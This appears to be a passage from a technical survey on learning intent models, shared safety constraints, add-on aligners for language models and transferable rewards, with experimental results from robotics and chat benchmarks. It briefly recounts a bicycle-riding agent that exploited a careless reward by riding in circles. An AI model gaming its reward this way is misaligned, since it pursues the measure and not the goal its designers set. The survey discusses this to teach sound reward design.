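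Researchers have made some progress on scale. *AssistanceZero* trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the problem, in which the assistant must infer what the human knows about the world from the human's actions. *ADAPT* (2025) trained a language model to ask informative questions during simulated tasks described in text. The model satisfied new users' preferences at a rate 8.6% higher than before training, and 6.1% higher than a language model prompted to reason step by step. These gains are modest, and the simulated tasks are much simpler than working in a real kitchen.

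Assistance may not require intent to be inside the policy. The network in *AssistanceZero* predicts the person's rewards as well as their actions, and the assistant uses those predictions to plan, so it contains something very like an intent model. The kitchen examples are evidence against fixing the intent model before the policy acts, rather than against keeping it separate. A separate model could support the same plans if it output its uncertainty and kept learning during the task, but the policy would have to be able to use that information. Most reward models return a single number, without the measure of uncertainty that could prompt a policy to stop and ask.

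### Reading the policy's activations

An outside judge sees only what a policy produces, such as an answer or a video of a robot. The policy's *hidden states*, the numbers its layers compute, may contain more information. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that a language model's hidden states were more alike for two answers with the same human preference label than for two with different labels, and that the difference grew in deeper layers. Their system, R2M, gives the policy's hidden states to the reward model.

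R2M adds a component that picks out relevant information from the policy's last layer and mixes it into the reward model's internal representation of the answer. At first the score depends entirely on that representation, but the policy's hidden states gain weight as training goes on. After each update to the policy, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one. To save compute, it updates only the added component and the final scoring layer.

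Huang and colleagues compared R2M with an ordinary reward model, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both. R2M raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for answer length. On a summarization task the gain was 6.3%. This suggests that the hidden states are useful, but the updates add no new human judgements. The reward model's own scores determine which answer in each pair is labelled better, and the model is then trained on those labels, so if it scores the wrong answer higher, the update will reinforce the mistake.

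The same idea can help predict when a robot is about to fail. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes SAFE, which works with a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. SAFE leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small network that computes a running failure score from the policy's internal features. The network learns the score from attempts that people or a program have labelled as successes or failures. SAFE then uses successful attempts to set a threshold and raises an alarm when the score crosses it. A similar monitor uses the activations of OpenVLA, an open robot policy, to flag moments within 15 steps of a failure.

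According to Liang and colleagues, monitors that read a policy's features can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene. That could be valuable for a robot holding a mug over a hard floor, because an alarm triggered by the mug slipping may come too late. But a failure score is narrower than an intent model. Someone has to decide which attempts count as failures before SAFE can learn to predict them, and it might not flag a policy that smoothly does the wrong thing unless the training examples include that mistake.

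The main drawback is that engineers have to refit these monitors for each policy, since two networks can represent the same situation with quite different numbers. R2M has a similar limitation, because the component it adds is trained to interpret one policy's hidden states. The parts that need refitting are small, but SAFE also needs labelled attempts from every new policy. Monitors that don't use a policy's hidden states avoid this problem. Sentinel, for example, prompts a general-purpose VLM to judge whether the robot will finish in time, and it can use the same prompt for any robot whose progress is visible on camera.

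## The case for separating only the limits: shared constraint models and add-on aligners

Two household robots may have different jobs, but neither should break the plates. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use a similar kitchen example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to argue that a robot can learn such a limit once, from demonstrations of several tasks, and then obey it in new ones. On this view, designers need to share only the constraint model and can leave the goals to each policy.

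The goal is also often easier to write down than the limits. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most rewards amount to doing one thing while avoiding others. A short travel time is a sensible goal for a human driver, who already knows not to endanger passers-by, but a reinforcement learning agent lacks that knowledge. Some of the missing rules, such as speed limits, are the same for every vehicle. A constraint model also has less to learn than a reward model, because it doesn't have to rank acceptable behaviours.

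### Learning a limit from what experts avoid

*Inverse constraint learning* infers a limit from demonstrations by an expert who obeys it. The usual version assumes that the learner already knows the task's reward. If the expert passed up an easy way to earn more reward, a limit probably ruled it out. Suppose the reward favours getting the mug to the sink quickly, and the shortest path runs past someone's face. If the expert takes a longer path, that suggests a limit on carrying the mug close to people's faces.

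Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a two-player game. J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π, and J(π, c) is its expected total cost under a candidate constraint c, which assigns a cost to forbidden behaviour.

Policy player: maximize J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(expert, c)

Constraint player: choose c to maximize J(π, c) − J(expert, c)

The game runs in rounds:

1. The policy player trains by reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc. The weight λ rises while the policy violates the current constraint more than the expert does.
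2. The constraint player compares the behaviour of all the policies so far with the expert's, and picks the constraint that charges the policies most relative to the expert.
3. The policy player trains again under the new constraint.

In the mug example, the first policy takes the path past the face, and the constraint player forbids it. The next policy may find a different shortcut, perhaps over a laptop, which the constraint player also forbids. Kim and colleagues proved that at least one constraint found this way yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert. That policy also breaks the true limit no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds. The proof covers only the task that the expert demonstrated, and the learned constraint may differ from the true one.

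### Using several tasks to narrow the constraint

A single task leaves most of the constraint undetermined. If the expert only carries mugs from the table to the sink, two constraints that differ only in how they treat the area around the cooker will fit the demonstrations equally well. Training can make this worse. Many reinforcement learning methods encourage a policy to vary its actions, so the policy visits places the expert never went, and the constraint player gains by forbidding all of them. The resulting robot is safe on the original task but can do almost no others.

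Kim and colleagues solve this by playing the game on several tasks at once, with a separate policy for each task and one constraint shared by all of them. If the expert avoids the cooker when carrying mugs but uses it when making soup, the constraint can't forbid the cooker altogether.

Identifying the constraint exactly would take many tasks. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward. A grid of 25 cells with four actions would need 100 policies. They also proved a more practical result, that if tasks come from a fixed distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them will work well on average for new tasks. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

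They tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. The learner saw expert demonstrations of ten tasks and never had access to the real maze. After one round, its policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks, and after more rounds the constraint approximately reproduced the walls. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them afterwards didn't work either.

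This is good evidence that a constraint can be shared between tasks. However, all ten tasks used the same maze and robot, and the experts were policies trained with the true walls. Human demonstrators would be less consistent and would probably avoid some places for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Moving a limit from one robot to another

Anwar and colleagues went further and imposed a constraint learned from one simulated robot on two others. Their network estimates how likely each combination of state and action is to be allowed. Training raises the estimate for the expert's behaviour and lowers it for the current policy's. It also includes a penalty to limit how much the network forbids.

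The first robot was an Ant with a 113-dimensional state and 8-dimensional actions. Its reward depended on how far it moved from its starting point, and moving backwards was easier than moving forwards. The limit prohibited the region behind x = −3, so the robot had to move forwards. The network learned this limit from 45 expert attempts of 500 steps each.

Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a plain classifier and a variant of GAIL, a well-known imitation learning method. The classifier learned to tell expert attempts from those of a policy trained without the limit. On the original Ant, their method and the GAIL variant both matched the expert, while the plain classifier did much worse.

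They then trained two new robots under the learned constraints. One was a second Ant with two legs disabled. The other, Point, is a much simpler robot that was rewarded for circling the origin anticlockwise at a distance of 10. About 40% of that circle lies behind x = −3, so the limit restricted the new task too.

| Constraint learned by | Original Ant | Point and the Ant with two disabled legs |
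|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues' method | Expert-level reward | Expert-level reward |
| GAIL variant | Expert-level reward | No violations, but less reward than a policy that ignored the limit |
| Plain classifier | Much less reward | No violations, but less reward than a policy that ignored the limit |

Anwar and colleagues present these results as learning curves without exact scores, averaged over ten runs for the original Ant and five for the new robots. The curves show why violations alone are a poor measure of a constraint model. Both baselines had no violations on the new robots because they prohibited so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. The GAIL variant's result is particularly useful because its performance on the original Ant gave no sign that its constraint would fail on other robots.

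The successful transfer to Point required changing the constraint network's input. Point has no legs, so a network that takes the Ant's 113-dimensional state as input can't run on it. Anwar and colleagues therefore learned the constraint again from the Ant's data, using only its x and y position. This was reasonable, but it means a person decided which information the two robots had in common.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that the limit was also very simple, and they test Anwar and colleagues' method on harder cases. One was a user's preference for slow movement, with a different maximum speed in each direction. Policies trained on the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method broke the true limit in 28% of steps, compared with 3% for Peng and Billard's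 method. Over-restriction was still a problem. In a task with tall cylinders as obstacles, one version of Peng and Billard's method identified 94% of the forbidden region, but more than half of what it prohibited was safe.

### Carrying a tray

All these methods need to know the task reward in advance, so the limits they learn are not fully separate from the goals. If the stated reward omits something the expert cares about, such as keeping quiet, the learner may treat noisy behaviour as forbidden.

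Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn the task reward and the constraint together. Their method first infers a total reward that explains the demonstrations, then splits it in two:

total reward = task reward + constraint term

The task reward can use only features that an engineer has chosen as relevant to the goal, such as the distance left to travel. The method finds the task reward of this kind that explains the most behaviour. The remainder becomes the constraint term, which the robot can combine with a new task reward.

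The main test was to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°. Jang and colleagues learned the constraint from 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then trained policies to carry other objects between new positions. Across 6,000 test environments, their method succeeded up to 89.1% of the time. Anwar and colleagues' method was the next best, but its success rate fell sharply when the object changed. Jang and colleagues found that the constraints learned by the earlier methods were strongly correlated with the original task's reward, so they still partly reflected the original goal.

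They also tried the method on a real Panda robot arm. It learned the constraint from 16 demonstrations with the bar and then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts. Because the robot stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether another robot could use the same constraint.

Later work covers more complicated limits. In simulation, *ILCL* (2025) learned a rule about stable contact, which a real robot then followed in new environments while fitting a peg into a shallow hole. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed, with tests on simulated vehicles and a seven-jointed arm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies learned collision-avoidance constraints to a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

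### Add-on aligners for language models

Developers of language models have a similar reason to separate out the limits, because otherwise they have to repeat alignment training for every new model. In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) train a small language model, called an *aligner*, to read a question and a larger model's answer and write a better answer. The aligner needs no access to the larger model's parameters, so the same aligner can work with any model that produces text.

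Ngweta and colleagues built aligners for ethics, factual accuracy and helpfulness. For each one, they wrote a few principles and five worked examples, then used these to prompt an existing model, Falcon-40B, to generate about 100,000 questions with flawed and corrected answers. Each aligner learns to produce the corrected answer y′ from the question x and the flawed answer y by minimizing −log p(y′ | x, y). A separate classifier, the *inspector*, learns from the same data to score answers from 0 to 1. An aligner rewrites an answer only if the matching inspector scores it below 0.5.

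Ngweta and colleagues argue that a small model can correct a large model's answers because an answer combines content, which takes a lot of knowledge, with style, which is much simpler. The large model has already supplied the content, so the aligner only has to learn how to change the style. This is plausible for rude or prejudiced answers but less so for factual errors, where the content itself is wrong, and they acknowledge that these remain difficult to correct.

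A similar project, *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used one corrector with 11 language models and reported improvements in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Ngweta and colleagues compared their results with those of this corrector and of the original models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred answers corrected by their best aligners, built from the small model Phi-2. The questions come from four harm categories of BeaverTails, a safety test.

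| Original model | Against the original answers | Against the chat-tuned version | Against Ji and colleagues' corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 79.9% | 68.7% | 38.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.1% | 66.3% | 35.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 79.7% | 71.5% | 39.1% |

The comparison with the original answers slightly overstates the aligners' benefit, since these models had no training as chatbots. More impressively, the same aligners beat the chat-tuned versions for three models from two families. Ji and colleagues' corrector did better still, perhaps because it was larger and was trained on data prepared by people and GPT-4. Ngweta and colleagues' aligners were less effective in the ten BeaverTails categories they were not designed for, so a shared aligner is less reliable for limits its designers did not anticipate.

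Correctors have a practical drawback, which is that they can't start until the large model has finished its answer. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) avoids most of the delay by combining the two models one token at a time. Its Residual Alignment Model multiplies their probabilities:

aligned(y given x) = large model(y given x) × small aligner(y given x) / Z(x)

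This resembles the exact solution to the RLHF problem, with the small aligner's probability in place of the exponential of the reward. The method is a form of *importance sampling*, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to match another. At each step, the system samples several possible next tokens from the large model, weights each by the aligner's probability, and picks one at random according to the weights. Suppose the large model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, while the aligner gives them 10% and 40%. The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the second word becomes twice as likely as the first.

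Only the small aligner needs training, which raises the probability it assigns to preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. The experiments paired a 1-billion-parameter aligner with Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter aligner with Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives results for large models already trained with DPO. Each figure is the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the system's answer to the one people had chosen in the dataset.

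| System | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 68.0% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.4% |
| With a corrector of Ji and colleagues' type | 55.3% | 70.1% | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| With the residual aligner | 72.2% | 79.9% | 75.4% | 74.8% |

The gains for Llama are useful, but some of those for Qwen are small enough to be due to chance on a 300-example test. The corrector made both models worse. A likely reason is that it had learned to fix the dataset's rejected answers and then had to work on much better ones. Reuse can therefore fail when the model being corrected improves.

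The same residual aligner also helped versions of the large models trained only with supervision, so it didn't need retraining for each version. But it only works with large models that divide text into the same tokens as it does, which mostly limits it to one family of models. Even Llama 2 and Llama 3 have different token vocabularies, and developers of closed models often don't publish theirs.

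In all these systems, changing the limit requires retraining the aligner. A classifier that takes its rules as input at run time avoids this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and a text, and determines whether the text breaks the policy. A company can change a rule by editing a document, and can use the same classifier to check any chatbot's output. The classifier must still interpret the rule correctly, which is harder when the rule is vague.

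### When the limit depends on the body

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) raises the most serious objection to sharing learned constraints between robots. It distinguishes the *failure set*, the states where something has already gone wrong, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. For a car in a forest, the failure set contains the states where the car has hit a tree, and the tube also includes being just in front of a tree at high speed.

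People usually want to share the failure set, because a tree is in the same place for every car. But an expert who avoids failure also stays out of the rest of the tube, where a crash is no longer avoidable. The two limits therefore permit the same expert behaviour, so safe demonstrations can't be used to distinguish them. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube rather than the failure set.

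The tube depends on what the robot can do. A robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 0.5 metres to stop if it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and 2 metres if it can brake at only 1. A constraint learned from the robot with weak brakes would keep the other robot needlessly far from walls. In simulations with a car-like robot and a round obstacle, Qadri and colleagues also found that the constraint learned from a less agile version of the robot covered a larger area.

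Transfer in the other direction is safer than it sounds, at least for training. If the robot with weak brakes trains under the other robot's constraint, it will learn to brake early, because braking late would take it into the forbidden region. Qadri and colleagues warn that a constraint from a moderately agile robot can make a clumsier one too cautious. That doesn't seem to follow if the agile robot can do everything the clumsier one can, because any path safe for the clumsier robot is also safe for the agile one, and a perfectly learned constraint would allow it. A run-time check is more dangerous, because if it intervenes only when the robot with weak brakes is 0.5 metres from the wall, the robot won't be able to stop in time.

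Qadri and colleagues note that earlier experiments often used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. This may partly explain why the Ant's constraint transferred so well. A possible remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several different robots and forbid only what all the constraints forbid, which should come closer to the failure set. Qadri and colleagues leave this for future work.

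### What is left after the bad options are gone

A constraint only rules out actions, so any good action has to come from the policy. Suppose a badly trained robot throws the mug 98% of the time, drops it from a height 1.5% of the time and sets it down gently 0.5% of the time. If we forbid throws and rescale the other probabilities, the robot will drop the mug three times out of four. If we forbid drops as well, it will always set the mug down gently, but only because that was already one of its options.

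For robots, this means that each policy still needs a good source of goals, and that a constraint that is too strict may make the task impossible. Aligners that rewrite answers partly meet the objection, because they replace a bad answer instead of just blocking it. But they then take over part of the policy's job, and a small model may not know enough to do it well. The residual aligner avoids this problem by choosing among the large model's own proposals, so it can't help when none of them is good.

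## When a learned reward means the same thing to a different agent

A learned goal can depend on the robot it came from, just as a learned limit can. Suppose action L takes robot 1 to a goal and action R takes it to a dead end. Robot 2 has its controls wired the other way round. A designer who learns a reward from robot 1 could end up with either of these:

| | Robot 1 takes L | Robot 1 takes R | Robot 2 takes L | Robot 2 takes R |
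|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it ends up | Goal | Dead end | Dead end | Goal |
| Reward learned on actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward learned on the state reached | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards are perfect for robot 1. For robot 2, the reward on actions leads to the dead end and the reward on states leads to the goal. Watching robot 1 for longer wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two rewards agree on everything robot 1 can do. Watching an expert steer robot 2 to the goal once would reveal it.

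### Hints that cancel out

The same mistake can be harder to see in a learned reward than in this example. The theory starts with Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who asked in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how an engineer can add hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. Hints can greatly speed up learning, but careless ones backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

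The safe kind of hint is *potential-based shaping*. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

shaped reward(s, a, s′) = reward(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra. If every state where an attempt can end has zero potential, the added terms over a whole attempt cancel except for −Φ(starting state). The agent can't change where it started, so the hints can't change which policy is best. Equivalently, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), which leaves their order unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive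 number, can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment.

The guarantee holds for any robot as long as the hint uses the state that the robot actually reached. A reward model that takes only a state and an action has no access to that state, so it can only store an average:

stored reward(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γE₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

E₁ averages over the states that robot 1 reaches after taking action a in state s. The stored version works as well as the original for robot 1, but it rewards robot 2 for the potential of states that robot 2 never entered.

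To see the effect, put a corridor between the fork and each end, so that every attempt takes two moves. Reaching the goal is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the corridor to the goal has a potential of 3. Robot 1 gets 3 for taking L at the fork and −2 for moving on from that corridor, which is the 1 for the goal minus the 3 it gives back. It gets 0 for taking R and 0 for moving on from the other corridor. The totals are:

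| | Robot 1 takes L | Robot 1 takes R | Robot 2 takes L | Robot 2 takes R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped, using the state reached | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped, stored by state and action | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Under the stored reward, robot 2 does best by going to the dead end, because it collects the 3 for taking L and never enters the corridor where it would lose that 3.

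### What the data leave open

Learning from an expert can't rule out stored shaping. Suppose the expert is noisy, taking better actions more often but not always the best one. Two rewards on states and actions explain such an expert equally well exactly when they differ by a stored shaping term, however many demonstrations there are. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to work in economics from 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond environments with finitely many states and actions.

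*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data from one environment. The comparisons in the table follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Data | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions best |
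| How often a noisy expert takes each action | Shaping, and how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole attempts | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for steps that are impossible for the robot |

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the reward stays with the same robot, because all the rewards that fit the data usually lead to the same best policy, but it matters with a new robot. Clip comparisons leave the least ambiguity, since a person can compare single steps. But robot 1 cannot arrive at the dead end by taking L, so no clip of robot 1 shows that step. A reward model that takes the state, the action and the next state as input could give it any score.

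The way a reward is split among outcomes can also make it transfer badly, even between robots that can reach all the same states. Suppose robot 1 places a mug safely nine times in ten and lets it slip once. A reward of 1 for a safe placement and 0 for a slip averages 0.9. So does a reward of 0 for a safe placement and 9 for a slip, so we can't distinguish the two from robot 1's demonstrations. For a clumsier robot that slips half the time, the first reward averages 0.5 and the second 4.5, so a clumsy grasp scores very well under the second.

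Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem has no worst-case limit. For any scores chosen for the actions whose results differ between the two environments, some reward fits the first environment perfectly and gives those actions exactly those average scores in the second. This applies to learning from demonstrations when the reward can depend on the next state. Comparisons avoid the problem because a person can compare an attempt that ends in a slip with one that doesn't. All these results describe the worst case, though, and a learning method that favours simple rewards might do better. They also optimistically assume that people choose as the model predicts.

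### Separating reward from shaping

One remedy is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as AIRL that does this while it learns from demonstrations. Like AGILE, it trains a policy alongside a network that tries to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. It differs in the form of that network:

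D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + policy(a given s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. As in AGILE, the network that estimates this probability trains alongside the policy, but here the network learns by adjusting g and h. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log policy(a given s). The −log policy(a given s) term encourages the policy to vary its actions.

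When training ends, the designer keeps g as the reward and discards h, which is meant to absorb the shaping. Because g depends only on the current state, it gives L and R the same reward at the fork, so any preference between them has to come from the states they lead to. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expected return from each state plus a constant.

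Without the split, f converges to the log probability that the expert takes each action. This is close to the implicit reward in DPO and has the same weakness when reused, because it rewards a new robot for copying the old one's actions.

Fu, Luo and Levine proved that a learned reward works under all dynamics if it makes the expert's policy optimal, both it and the true reward depend only on the state, and the environment's states are all *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. A chute shows why links matter. If it carries robot 1 from top to bottom whatever the robot does, a reward for reaching the bottom and a slightly smaller one for entering the top would produce the same behaviour. A robot that could climb out halfway would behave differently under the two. Fu, Luo and Levine also proved that when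 the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can work under all dynamics only if it does too.

The linking condition is too weak when outcomes are random. If the odds of reaching the goal or the dead end were the same for every action, those states would be linked, but the expert would act at random whatever the reward was, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the exact condition, which is that Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] must depend on the action for every non-constant potential Φ, so the robot's actions must affect where it goes.

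### Mazes and a disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine first tried AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When the reward depended on both state and action, a policy trained on it under new dynamics did only slightly better than random.

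In the next test, the agent had to pass a maze wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. New policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on both states and actions favored the old route, which was now blocked. A policy copied unchanged from the first maze scored −29.9, and a policy trained on a state-only reward from an earlier method scored −41.8 (higher is better).

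The last transfer test changed the robot's body. AIRL learned a reward from a four-legged Ant running forwards. A new policy then trained on that reward with an Ant whose front legs were shrunk and disabled, and learned to turn round and crawl with the hind legs.

| What the disabled Ant used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
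| New policy trained on the earlier method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Old policy, copied without retraining | −58.8 |

This is one of the clearest early demonstrations that a learned reward can remain useful when the policy learned with it no longer is. However, the new policy scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. The new body was also the old one with parts disabled, so the same inputs and motor commands still applied.

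*oIRL* (2020) reports that AIRL scored −11.6 on an Ant with legs twice as long, compared with 142.9 for training on the true reward. However, *oIRL* transferred AIRL's policy without retraining, so the result doesn't show whether the learned reward would have worked.

### What a state-only reward leaves out

A state-only reward can't penalize effort or distinguish between actions that lead to the same state. If the state includes a mug's speed, the reward can penalize a robot for letting the mug hit the sink too fast, but it can't penalize energy wasted on the way there unless the state also records energy use. Adding such records works around the restriction, but it may also make the reward depend again on details of a particular robot's body.

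Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when nothing changes after training. On a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, Fu, Luo and Levine report a score of 1,839.8 for AIRL with a reward on states and actions and 891.9 with a state-only one. On the ordinary Ant the gap was smaller, at 1,238.6 against 1,089.3. *f-IRL* (2020) learns a reward more simply, without the extra network h, but that reward still depends only on states, and its guarantee relies on AIRL's theorem.

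*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) lets the reward depend on actions again. Its method, DARL, compresses the state and the action separately and trains the compressed versions to contain as little information as possible about the next state. Shaping depends on the next state, so a reward computed from these compressed versions can't contain much of it. The final reward network is also often inaccurate on the behaviour of an agent that has just started learning, so DARL averages many versions of the network saved during training.

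They tested the rewards on four simulated robots under randomly changed gravity. As each new policy trained, they counted how often the learned reward and the true one agreed on whether an update had improved the policy.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 91% | 57% | 53% |
| Half-Cheetah | 92% | 29% | 51% |
| Hopper | 93% | 56% | 24% |
| Walker2d | 94% | 61% | 42% |

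Guessing would give about 50%, so AIRL's state-only reward was of little use here, though it succeeded in the maze. Part of DARL's advantage comes from the averaging, which would help even if the dynamics stayed the same. But when Luo and colleagues switched off the compression penalty for Half-Cheetah, the reward still worked in the original environment but failed completely in the changed one. Too strong a penalty also hurt, because it removed information the reward needed. This loss is hard to avoid, since an action is often good or bad only because of the state it leads to.

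### Learning from more than one set of dynamics

A designer can collect demonstrations from several robots or environments instead of restricting the reward. This rules out false rewards that fit only some of the demonstrations. In the example at the fork, one expert takes L and the other takes R, so a reward for L can't explain both. Earlier work showed that two sets of dynamics can be enough to determine a reward on states and actions up to a constant, as long as the two sets share no shaping terms except constants.

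*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that this test isn't enough when demonstrations are limited. Its counterexample has two states, and the true reward is 1 for being in the second. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and a very slight effect in another, so the experts in both act almost at random. The opposite reward, which penalizes the second state, explains their behavior nearly as well as the true reward, and the two environments still pass the test. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the opposite reward performs badly.

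They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ between the two sets of shaping terms, ignoring the constants that every environment shares. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then a policy trained on it under any dynamics will fall short of the best possible by at most

ε / (c × sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. An angle of 10° makes this limit about 66 times weaker than an angle of 90°. In practice c can be tiny, so the formula is more useful for showing what helps than for predicting performance. A second theorem covers a reward learned from one expert, which transfers if the new dynamics are similar enough to the old. This might cover a slightly heavier mug, but it wouldn't cover reversed controls.

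Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a grid world in which wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra cell. One expert faced north wind and the other east wind. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned reward in a grid with south wind, and in a windless grid where each action did what a different action used to do. The second test is close to the swapped robots, except that neither expert had the altered controls. In both tests, stronger training winds gave a larger angle and better transfer.

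### Choosing where to gather demonstrations

A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so a lab with a limited budget needs to choose which dynamics to collect demonstrations under. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing them.

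The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and learns the weights. It begins with a warm-up that cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate. In each later round, it calculates how strongly the best policy under each set of dynamics depends on the weights that are still most uncertain. The expert then gives a demonstration under the dynamics where this dependence is greatest.

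After the warm-up, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to d* · d / N. N is the total number of demonstrations, d is the number of independent directions in the weights that the dynamics can reveal, and d* is a related number that also reflects the noise in the data. The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. If the designer instead cycles through p sets of dynamics, the analysis gives d* · p / N, which is worse whenever p is larger than d. For dynamics outside the available set, there is a second error term, which covers whatever none of the available dynamics can reveal and doesn't shrink with more demonstrations.

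Villin and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method had 100 demonstrations, and the methods that used several dynamics could choose from ten. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the ten training dynamics were about equally different from each other, and in the second, some were much more distinctive than others.

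| Method | Evenly varied dynamics | Unevenly varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing actively made little difference when the dynamics varied evenly, because cycling already worked well, but it helped much more when they varied unevenly. The last two rows show that rewards do not always transfer better than policies. With demonstrations from only one set of dynamics, copying the expert's policy worked better on unseen dynamics than learning a reward and training new policies on it.

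In a second experiment, the method could choose among 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. These are still informative, because an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

The version without a warm-up did best in these harder tests, but the guarantee covers only the version with one. The experiments were small enough to compute each optimal policy exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards for future work. A more basic limit is that all the dynamics must have the same states and actions. A gripper handling objects of different weights meets this requirement, but a one-armed and a two-armed robot do not, because they have different joints and look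 different on camera.

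## Why a reward that trained one policy can fail to train the next

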